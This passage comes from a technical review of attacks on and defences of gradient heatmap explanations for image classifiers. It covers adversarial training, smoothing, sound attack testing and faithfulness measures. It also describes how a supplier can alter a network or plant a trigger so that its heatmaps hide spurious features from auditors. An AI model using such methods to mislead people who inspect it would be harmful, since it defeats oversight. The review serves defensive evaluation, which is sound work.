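If $g$ satisfied this for every direction perpendicular to the map, the surfaces of constant output of $g$ would be flat near the image, so no attack there could change the heatmap's pattern. This approach directly addresses the cause given in the 2019 geometric account and avoids the second derivatives that make heatmap penalties slow.

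Step 3 is the weak point because a standard colour image has more than 150,000 directions at right angles to the map, and a random one is unlikely to be close to the direction an attacker would choose. Tang's group report that ATEX makes networks more resistant to manipulation, produces smoother heatmaps and improves later adversarial training.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the change to an image that most quickly reduces the probability of the predicted class points exactly opposite to that probability's gradient heatmap. If the heatmap changes direction sharply between nearby images, so does the best direction of attack. Adversarial training that defends against only one direction could then leave the network vulnerable to attacks in other directions, so they expect it to help more when a network's heatmaps are stable.

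### Choosing between the defences

If the only goal is a stable gradient map, adversarial training is not clearly the best choice. Softplus training did at least as well as any other usable defence on the three convolutional networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, and a large learning rate is the easiest defence to try. The advantage of adversarial training is that it helped on every network and dataset they tested, and also against two other groups' attacks on CIFAR-10.

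The choice changes if predictions also need protection. Averaging heatmaps and SmoothGrad do not alter the network, so an attacker can change its predictions as easily as before. Adversarial training is designed to prevent this, and the rise from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 shows a large effect. Gradient penalties may also help, as Ross and Doshi-Velez found in work cited by Lunk and colleagues. Mehrpanah's group did not measure whether softplus or a large learning rate protects predictions.

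Averaging, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are the only options for someone who cannot retrain the network. An auditor, for example, has to explain the model a company uses, and a retrained version might make its decisions for different reasons. A developer who is still choosing a model can also train one adversarially, or download an ImageNet classifier already trained that way, as Lunk and colleagues did.

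Neither Rieger and Hansen nor Mehrpanah and colleagues compared AGG-Mean with an adversarially trained network. Their results can't be combined to make the comparison, because Rieger and Hansen used long, targeted attacks on a VGG-16, while Mehrpanah and colleagues used short, untargeted attacks on other networks. A direct test would attack the AGG-Mean heatmap of an ordinary network and the gradient map of its adversarially trained counterpart with the same attack budget. It could also include AGG-Mean on the adversarially trained network, since a defender could use both.

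## Stronger attacks and the assumptions they break

Even with equal budgets, a test like that would cover only the changes its rules permit. Most tests of heatmap defences let the attacker add only a small amount to each pixel value, limit the number of steps in the attack and don't allow changes to the network. A defence that does well in these tests can still fail against an attacker who ignores those limits.

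### Changes other than small additions to pixels

The bounds and certificates measure a change by subtracting the original image from the altered one, pixel by pixel, which only roughly matches what a viewer notices. If an image has vertical black and white stripes, each two pixels wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips half the pixels between black and white, although the picture looks almost the same. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that change has length 274. Brightening a photograph of the same size by adding 5% of the range to every value is a change of length 19. The pixel certificates of Anani's group cover lengths up to about 0.10, so they remain true but don't apply to either change.

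In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) therefore let the attacker shift parts of the image slightly and change its colours, as well as add small amounts to pixels. Ajalloeian's doctoral thesis, *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), describes the experiments in detail.

The test used a VGG-16 and 320 ImageNet images for SmoothGrad, its uniform-noise version and β-smoothing. It used two ResNet-18 networks and 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for defences that need retraining. One network was adversarially trained with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The other was trained with CURE, which resembles SSR and penalises the strongest curvature. The thesis leaves out SSR itself because SSR's public code did not reproduce the published results.

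The attacker tried to give each image the heatmap of another image, as in the attacks by Dombrowski's group. Ajalloeian measured the cosine distance between the manipulated heatmap and its target, and checked how visible the change to each image was with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

| Defence | Additive changes only | With shifts and recolouring as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
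| β-smoothing | the most resistant of the three smoothing methods | almost as close to the target as for an undefended gradient map, with an equally or less visible change |
| SmoothGrad and uniform smoothing | almost as close to the target as for an undefended gradient map, but with a more visible change | somewhat closer still, with an equally or less visible change |
| CURE | less resistant than adversarial training | only slightly closer to the target |
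| Adversarial training | the more resistant of the two trained networks | clearly closer to the target, but not as close as for an ordinary network |

The 2022 abstract describes smoothed heatmaps as robust "primarily against additive attacks". This description fits β-smoothing best, because SmoothGrad was already fairly easy to manipulate with additive changes if the attacker accepted a more visible result, and adversarial training still gave some protection against all three kinds of change together. In one example picture, however, the combined attack made the adversarially trained network's heatmap look very similar to the target, while the additive attack hardly altered it.

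The thesis gives these results only in charts, so it is hard to say exactly how much protection each defence lost. Ajalloeian also concludes that retraining protects heatmaps better than smoothing does. That may well be right, but Ajalloeian tested the two groups of defences on different networks and images, so the experiment doesn't compare them directly.

It is also unclear whether shifts and recolouring affect heatmaps in any special way. The attacks were matched by visibility, and at the same visibility a shift may change pixel values much more. If so, the curvature account still holds, and the defences failed because the attacker made larger pixel changes than they were built to handle. A defender could try adding shifts and colour changes to adversarial training. The thesis suggests more generally that methods for protecting predictions could help.

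An attacker can also make large changes to very few pixels. In another chapter, Ajalloeian looks for attacks that change as few input features as possible, and finds that an attacker can hide the $k$ most important features of a heatmap by changing fewer than $k$ features. These attacks worked on tabular data as well as images. Changing two pixels from black to white shifts six colour values by their full range. The total change has length 2.4, which is again far outside the certified radius. This kind of manipulation is also more natural for a loan application, since an applicant is more likely to misstate one or two entries than to adjust all of them slightly.

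### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

If an attack fails, the heatmap may be stable or the attack may have been poor. Attacks on heatmaps are particularly easy to get wrong, because most of them rely on an optimiser that uses the derivative of the heatmap with respect to each pixel. For a gradient map, that is the second derivative of the class score, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

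At point A of the two-unit network, for example, a tiny step in any direction leaves the gradient unchanged, so an optimiser that follows the derivative of the heatmap would get no signal and not move. The heatmap would then appear perfectly stable in the test, even though the gradient turns by 45 degrees at a kink only 0.014 away.

The usual remedy is to optimise the image on a smooth copy of the network, as in Rieger and Hansen's attacks. Ajalloeian does this with a softplus sharp enough to stay close to the ReLU. With $\beta = 100$, the slope of the $w_1$ unit at A changes at a rate of about 16 per unit of its input, so the optimiser has a gradient to follow.

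Skipping this step could make the defence seem harmful in a comparison. A network trained with softplus has useful second derivatives, while an undefended ReLU network does not, so a naive attack would make progress only against the defended network.

Randomness causes a different problem. Programs estimate SmoothGrad's average by sampling, typically with limited precision, as Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) note in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. The attacker's signal is then an estimate too. Suppose the true signal in a useful direction is 1, and the signal from a single noisy copy varies around it with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging $N$ copies reduces this to $20/\sqrt{N}$:

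| Noisy copies per step | 10 | 50 | 1,600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the signal | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

With 10 or 50 copies, the optimiser often moves in the wrong direction. These errors partly cancel over many small steps, so they weaken short attacks most. An attacker can reduce the apparent protection by running the attack for longer or using more copies.

A tester can also remove the randomness by reusing the same noise at every step. But the tester should then compute the final heatmap with fresh noise, because the attack may have adapted to those particular noisy copies of the image without moving the true average much. The tester should also compute SmoothGrad twice on the unaltered image, with different noise each time. If the two maps differ noticeably, some of the change after an attack comes from the sampling.

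Some tests use random changes to the input rather than searching for harmful ones. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. To measure robustness, the researchers drew 10 random neighbours of each input and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change approached zero on all three datasets as they used more copies per explanation, which they took as evidence that both methods are robust.

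The neighbours were made with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the noise inside the explanation methods had a standard deviation of 1, so the original and its neighbour averaged over nearly the same region. As with the noise tests of regularised networks, random draws are also unlikely to find a harmful direction when there are many features. Random neighbours would be a more serious test on tabular data with only a few features.

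The attacker's goal also matters. In the R2ET comparison, attacks on the ranking of the features did more damage than attacks on the distance between heatmaps. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2022), which also presents R2ET, describes the method as having a certified guarantee that obstructs all attacks and so avoids an arms race. That claim is too strong for the trained networks, because the MNIST network still lost about 14% of its top pixels to the ranking attack.

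Unequal attack budgets can produce the same illusion, and they complicate the results for both AGG-Mean and β-smoothing.

An attacker may not need to follow the heatmap's derivative. *eXIAA* criticises earlier attacks for requiring many steps and access to the network's weights, and proposes one that takes a single step. A defence that works only by obstructing an optimiser may do little against such an attack.

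### The precedent from defences of predictions

Research on defending predictions against ordinary adversarial examples has already shown that weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, for example by adding randomness or processing steps without a helpful derivative. Attacks designed to work around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

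Adaptive attacks then became a standard part of such papers, but many were poorly designed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. But it shows that readers have to check how well a paper's adaptive attack suited the defence.

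Heatmap attacks face two obstacles that closely resemble those in the 2018 study. A ReLU network gives them no helpful derivative, and SmoothGrad adds randomness. Some heatmap defences are therefore likely to do worse as attacks improve, as β-smoothing did when the attacker could also shift and recolour the image.

This precedent only partly applies to heatmaps. An attack on a prediction usually either changes the label or doesn't, so a defence can go from apparent success to total failure. A heatmap can change gradually, so a better attack might only reduce the defence's advantage. The heatmap attacker also has to keep the network's output nearly constant, which makes the optimisation harder and a failed attack weaker evidence that the defence works.

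Low curvature also differs from an obfuscated gradient. If a network has low curvature throughout a neighbourhood, its gradient map is stable there under any attack, because the curvature bound does not depend on how the attack works. Training may not achieve this, however. A Hessian penalty reduces curvature at the training images but may leave it high between them, and a strong attack is one way to check.

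### When the attacker supplies the network

All of this assumes the attacker cannot change the network. Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that whoever supplies a network can alter its heatmaps while leaving its predictions nearly the same. Defences against input manipulation were not designed to stop this.

The two kinds of manipulation are not always distinct. Ajalloeian points out that a dishonest owner could build the harmful noise into the network's input layer, so that even an untouched image gets a false heatmap. The example in the thesis is a model that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands but relies on a letter "L" in the picture. A manipulated heatmap could hide this from a doctor who might have noticed it in an accurate one.

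A small example shows why stability is no protection. Suppose images have two pixels, and the second is always white, with a value of 1, like part of a blank border. Compare these two networks:

$$g(x) = x_1, \qquad \tilde{g}(x) = x_1 + 10\,(x_2 - 1)$$

The networks $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ give the same output for every real image. The gradient map of $g$ is (1, 0), while that of $\tilde{g}$ is (1, 10), which puts most of the importance on the meaningless border. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline also give misleading maps. The altered network is linear, so it has no curvature. No input manipulation can change its gradient map, so it would get a perfect score in any test of the map's stability. Smoothing or averaging over noise returns the same misleading map.

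*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that something similar is possible for any classifier. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, often called the data manifold. A supplier can alter the network's gradients without changing its behaviour on the data by changing how it responds outside that part.

Their defence is to keep only the part of the heatmap that lies along the manifold. The reason this works is fairly simple. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any path through real images. Two networks with the same output along the whole path must also have outputs that change at the same rate, so

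$$\nabla g \cdot \dot\gamma = \nabla \tilde{g} \cdot \dot\gamma$$

The two gradients can therefore differ only at right angles to every direction in which real images vary. Projecting both gradients onto those directions removes the difference. In the example, real images vary only in the first pixel, so the projection turns both (1, 0) and (1, 10) into (1, 0).

Two conditions limit the guarantee. The defender has to estimate the manifold from data, which is difficult for photographs, and the two networks must agree exactly on it. For example, adding $0.01 \sin(1000\,x_1)$ to $g$ changes its output by at most 0.01, but it can change the derivative by as much as 10 in a direction in which real images vary. Smoothing would remove a ripple this fine, so combining the two defences might be useful.

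Methods that query the network on altered inputs have the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey report that Slack and colleagues showed a model can discriminate on real data while LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, make it look fair. Both methods test the model on artificial inputs unlike the real data, and the model can behave differently on those inputs.

Inspecting the heatmaps for anything unusual may not help much either, because the misleading maps in *DiffGradCAM* are designed to have the entropy, or spread of importance, expected from that kind of model. The paper's proposed defence is a contrastive map, which uses the network's choice between classes instead of a single class score.

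### Heatmaps that change only when a marker appears

A supplier can also train a network to behave normally until a marker, such as a small square, appears in the image. Checking ordinary images would then reveal nothing wrong. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) studied three such attacks by Noppel and colleagues. One changes only the heatmap, another changes both the heatmap and the prediction, and a third changes the prediction but keeps the original heatmap, so the explanation gives no sign of the change.

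They first checked whether training with softplus, at $\beta = 5$, would prevent the attacks. They report that all three still succeeded. The median rank correlation with the original heatmaps was below 0.3 for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a related method. This measure is a little odd for the attack meant to leave the heatmap unchanged, and softplus itself may account for part of the difference. Even so, there is no reason to expect low curvature to help here, because the marker is a visible change that the network has learned to respond to.

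Their own defence modifies batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each channel and then applies a learned scale and shift. They found that these learned values contribute to the attack. Their method needs no retraining. It discards the learned values when the network is used, and rescales each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch of images.

The table shows results on images with the marker for the attack that changes only the heatmap. The error is the mean squared difference from the original network's heatmap. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

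| Dataset and method | Error, no defence | Error, defended | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, gradient map | 0.13 | 0.03 | 82% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.05 | 89% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, Relevance-CAM | 0.28 | 0.02 | 89% | 86% |
| GTSRB, gradient map | 0.10 | 0.03 | 80% | 10% |
| GTSRB, Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.09 | 96% | 96% |
| GTSRB, Relevance-CAM | 0.33 | 0.03 | 96% | 96% |

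The defence worked well for the two coarser methods. For the gradient map on traffic signs, it made the heatmap look better but ruined the predictions. When the attack on CIFAR-10 optimised structural similarity instead of squared error, the gradient map's error fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of the gradient method itself.

The method works best with batches of more than five images, so one image's heatmap depends partly on the others in its batch. It also needs a network with batch normalisation layers. Networks without these layers were just as easy to attack, and Kadir's group leave defending them to future work. They argue that when a network does have these layers, an attacker who avoids their learned scale and shift would usually damage the network's accuracy on ordinary images, which an accuracy check would reveal.

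### What a sound test requires

A convincing test of a heatmap defence has to meet several conditions:

1. The attacker knows the defence and targets the defended heatmap. For a ReLU network this means using a smooth copy during the attack, and for SmoothGrad it means enough noisy copies to give a reliable signal. A random search with the same budget makes a useful check, since a proper attack should easily beat it.
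2. Every method faces the same budget, in both the size of the change and the amount of optimisation. Where one attack needs more steps than another to level off, each should run until further steps make no difference.
3. The results cover a range of budgets. One defence may be better against changes of 2 brightness levels and worse against changes of 16. The largest budget should also be big enough for the attack to succeed. If the attacker may replace the image with another that gets the same output and has the target heatmap, and the attack still fails, then the attack is at fault.
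4. The attacker can make several kinds of change, including shifts, recolouring and large changes to a few pixels. The test should match them by how visible they are, ideally to people. If the network comes from someone with a motive to mislead, the test also has to consider model manipulation.
5. Accuracy appears beside stability, for the network that produces the heatmap. Otherwise the defended gradient map on traffic signs would count as a success, although the network behind it was right only 10% of the time.

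## When a stable heatmap is not a faithful one

A defence could pass a test that meets all five conditions and still be useless. For example, a heatmap that is the same for every image can't be manipulated, but it explains nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that this constant heatmap is optimal if stability is the only goal.

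β-smoothing, which computes the heatmap with softplus in place of ReLU, comes close to this extreme when $\beta$ is very low. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the slope of every softplus unit approaches one half, whatever its input. In the two-unit network used earlier, the heatmap then becomes (0.71, 0) for every image.

A heatmap needs to be faithful as well as stable. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the network used to compute its output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. No one can directly observe why a network produced an output, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), whether these tests measure the right thing is still an open problem.

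### How researchers test faithfulness

A deletion test blanks out the highest-ranked parts of an image, for instance with grey, and records how fast the class score falls. Rieger and Hansen ran this kind of test on their averages. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, object that the result depends on the replacement value and the order of removal. An image with grey holes is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange. Retraining the network on images with holes avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different network.

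A deletion score means little without a control. In their longer paper, Rieger and Hansen used an edge detector as a control, which draws the outlines in an image without using any information about the network. Every explanation method except LIME beat it. Either LIME did badly on these networks or the test partly rewards outlines.

**Infidelity.** Yeh and colleagues treat a heatmap as a prediction of how the score will respond when the image changes. For a random change $I$,

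$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot h(x) - (g(x) - g(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the score drop the heatmap predicts when $I$ is subtracted from the image, and the second is the actual drop. A value of 0 means every prediction is right.

The tester has to choose which changes to include, and that choice can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient map is the best possible heatmap for vanishingly small changes to one pixel at a time. For a particular way of removing random groups of features, the Shapley value is the best explanation. Someone who favours a method could therefore pick the changes that suit it.

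In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that replaces some of a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the heatmap. A heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. The constant heatmap rightly fails this test.

The outcome of a randomisation test can depend on whether the heatmap keeps the signs of its scores. Yeh's group randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps. It was 0.10 to 0.18 for the gradient map and integrated gradients, with or without smoothing. When they ignored the signs, as in many published heatmaps, it rose to between 0.57 and 0.62. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a heatmap can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

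Different tests can rank the same methods differently. In Rieger and Hansen's deletion tests, either Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad was the best single method on four of the five ImageNet networks. Both methods did considerably worse than the others on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the researchers removed random sets of pixels and correlated the drop in the score with the total importance of those pixels. The smaller images may explain part of the difference.

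*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone choosing a faithfulness criterion must justify the choice by what the explanation is for and what the rules require it to disclose. Its example is the notice telling a loan applicant why a bank refused credit.

### The objection that a smoothed heatmap explains another network

At point A of the two-unit network, (0.49, −0.51), softplus with $\beta = 1$ gives a heatmap about 37 degrees away from the ReLU network's gradient, compared with only 8 degrees at point B.

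Some error of this kind is unavoidable. The true gradients at A and B are 45 degrees apart, so a heatmap that is the same at both points must be at least 22.5 degrees off at one of them. If faithfulness means matching the gradient at the exact image, a heatmap that stays the same across a kink is always unfaithful on at least one side.

Rieger and Hansen object to softplus smoothing because one network makes the decision and another produces the explanation, which they say "defeats the purpose of the explanation". The second network may not make the same decisions. In the Imagenette tests, putting softplus into a trained ResNet-50 cut its accuracy to 10%.

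Smoothing can also hide real differences between networks. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) compared the gradient maps of an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one. Several noise-removal methods made the two networks' maps look about 1.5 times as similar as their unprocessed gradients. An auditor who compares two models by their smoothed maps could therefore miss a difference that matters.

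Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the objection to other methods. They treat SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as explanations of a substitute network, and measure the "explanation gap" by comparing how much fine detail the heatmaps of the original and substitute networks contain. This measure does not depend on where the detail is. Shifting a heatmap sideways, and wrapping the pixels that leave one edge around to the other, does not change the amount of detail at any scale, so a heatmap that marks the wrong place could have a gap of zero.

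### The reply that a local average can describe the network better

A gradient describes the network's response to extremely small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a visible part of the image were different. A heatmap averaged over the neighbourhood may predict that better. The table reports a test at point A that changes one pixel at a time by 0.4. The last three columns give the score change predicted by each heatmap.

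| Change to the image | Actual change in the score | Plain gradient | Softplus, β = 1 | Softplus, β near 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise pixel 1 | +0.55 | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| Lower pixel 1 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| Raise pixel 2 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Lower pixel 2 | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Infidelity | – | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

The plain gradient is exactly right for two changes and wrong by 0.27 for the other two, which cross the kink. Softplus with $\beta = 1$ has a lower infidelity overall, although its heatmap is 37 degrees from the gradient. With $\beta$ near 0, the heatmap is constant and infidelity is higher than without smoothing. The lowest infidelity any heatmap can reach on these four changes is 0.018, at (1.04, −0.37).

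If the changes are only 0.01, none reaches the kink, so the plain gradient predicts all four perfectly and the smoothed heatmap does not. At least in this example, the objection is correct for tiny changes and the reply for larger ones.

Yeh's group give a more extreme example in favour of smoothing. Their function of two features, $a$ and $b$, has alternating bands in which it rises with only $a$ or only $b$. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which gives $b$ no weight, even though raising $b$ by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2 and is nearly the same everywhere.

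### Whether stability has to cost faithfulness

The same group prove a condition under which smoothing lowers infidelity. Their bound multiplies the average infidelity of the unsmoothed heatmaps at nearby images by

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small if the network's response to the chosen changes varies little across the nearby images, relative to the errors in the heatmaps. $C_2$ is small if those errors differ in sign and cancel in the average. Smoothing is then more accurate for the same reason that averaging several estimates can be. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to 0.71, but the bound only makes sense below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

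They tested this on 50 images per dataset, measuring sensitivity and infidelity, both of which are better when lower. For sensitivity, they scaled the heatmaps to length one and took the largest change among 50 random neighbours of each image, so no attacker was involved. For infidelity, they removed square patches from the images.

| Dataset and heatmap | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
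| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

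Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both sensitivity and infidelity for every method and dataset, which is nearly true, but the sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10 did not change. On ImageNet, smoothing halved the sensitivity and left infidelity almost the same. A heatmap designed to minimise infidelity reached 0.04 there, so the smoothed heatmaps were still far from the best possible. These results are good evidence that moderate smoothing needn't make a heatmap less faithful, but weaker evidence that it makes one much more faithful.

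When the group increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The two-unit network shows the same pattern.

A drop in infidelity may also be too small to help anyone. In another experiment, each input had a picture of a bird or frog on one side and a caption on the other. One network relied only on the picture and another only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at heatmaps and guessed which half the network had used, giving 32 answers per method. Smoothing the gradient map lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people were right 50% of the time with the smoothed map and 47% without smoothing, both close to chance. With a heatmap that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. That heatmap had an advantage, because the researchers had computed it by removing the left or right half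 of the input, the same halves people had to choose between.

Tan and Tian (2023) are more pessimistic in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, where they prove that SmoothGrad involves a trade-off in which an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more stable. This is consistent with the 2019 results, because the trade-off may begin only after a certain amount of smoothing. Tan and Tian say they are the first to introduce the trade-off, but Yeh's group had already discussed the possibility and observed infidelity rising under heavy smoothing.

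Tan and Tian also argue that a robust network gives stable explanations without any further defence. This can't be true in general if "robust" only means that the network's predictions are hard to change. The network $0.1\max(x_1, x_2)$ is a counterexample, because its predictions are hard to change but its heatmap is not.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) proves that stronger smoothing lowers faithfulness, but it measures faithfulness by closeness to the plain gradient map, which smoothing can never improve. It also defines stability as robustness to randomness in training the network rather than to changes in the image.

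*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. The constant heatmap is a counterexample to any strict version of this claim. However, Yeh's group prove that if a heatmap changes much more between neighbouring images than the network does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. For example, raising pixel 2 by 0.4 changes the score by −0.01 at A and by 0 at B, but the plain gradients predict −0.28 and 0. The true effects are almost equal, so two such different predictions can't both be right. An unstable heatmap is therefore suspect as a guide to larger changes, but stability doesn't show that a heatmap is right.

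### What an average of methods describes

SmoothGrad describes a specific function, the network's output averaged over noise. It is much harder to say which computation AGG-Mean describes, because it includes guided backpropagation and LRP, which are not derivatives of the score.

In the earlier example, a pixel's effect levels off at a value of 1. When the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is 0, which correctly describes the effect of a small change, and integrated gradients gives 1, which is the correct total contribution. Averaging the two gives 0.5, which is neither the effect of a small change nor the total contribution.

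Rieger and Hansen's argument that averaging reduces error assumes that each image has one true heatmap, which all the methods estimate. If the methods measure different things, there may be no such heatmap. The result they cite from Yeh's group doesn't support AGG-Mean either. They cite it as showing that a combination of two popular methods is optimal for fidelity, but that combination smooths integrated gradients over a chosen set of changes rather than averaging the finished heatmaps of different methods.

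The averaged heatmap's individual scores have no precise meaning, but its good deletion scores on ImageNet suggest that it is still useful for finding important regions.

### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

In an appendix, Rieger and Hansen compared heatmaps with human annotations of 90 images. The annotations come from a benchmark by Mohseni and Ragan, in which ten people marked the parts they found important. The table shows the cosine similarity between the annotations and the heatmaps, where 1 means identical patterns.

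| Heatmap | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM averaged | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

AGG-Mean matched or beat each single method, and the average of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did better than AGG-Mean. Rieger and Hansen chose those two methods because they had scored best on the same images, so the pair's advantage might be smaller on new ones.

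These scores measure plausibility, because the annotators marked what mattered to them and had no information about the networks. If a network recognises birds from their captions, a faithful heatmap marks the caption and scores worse than an unfaithful one that marks the bird. Heatmaps that agree with people could even do harm by hiding the sort of mistake that an auditor is looking for.

Cosine similarity also favours broad, smooth heatmaps. Suppose people mark a quarter of an image. A heatmap that highlights only a scattered tenth of the marked pixels, all equally, scores just $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, although every pixel it highlights is in the marked region. A blank heatmap, which gives every pixel the same score and so explains nothing, gets $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.50, which is higher than any of the scores in the table for the gradient map, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients.

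### Changing the network instead of the heatmap

Regularisation avoids the objection about a different network, because the network with low curvature is the one that makes the predictions. Low curvature also makes the gradient a better guide to larger changes. If the Hessian norm is at most $H^*$ between $x$ and $x - I$, then

$$\big|\,I \cdot \nabla g(x) - (g(x) - g(x - I))\,\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} H^* \|I\|^2$$

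Squaring and averaging this gives a limit on infidelity. The same $H^*$ limits how much the gradient map can change, so lowering the curvature lowers both limits. For a linear network, the gradient map is constant and perfectly faithful, because the network responds to input changes in the same way for every image.

Yeh and colleagues found lower infidelity on an adversarially trained MNIST network. It fell from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradient times input, from 1.78 to 0.21 for integrated gradients, and by a similar proportion, from 0.46 to 0.06, for the heatmap designed to minimise it. Part of the drop may be an effect of scale, since infidelity is a squared change in the score and adversarial training makes scores change less.

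Training with smooth activations has a similar aim. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that networks trained with a smoothed ReLU produced plain gradient maps with less fine detail. Smoothing these maps afterwards removes less, which leaves a smaller gap between the explanation and the network.

A dishonest supplier can make a heatmap that is stable and perfectly faithful by the infidelity measure but still misleading. The altered network $x_1 + 10(x_2 - 1)$ is linear, so its gradient map correctly predicts the effect of any change, including changes to $x_2$, a border pixel that never varies in real images.
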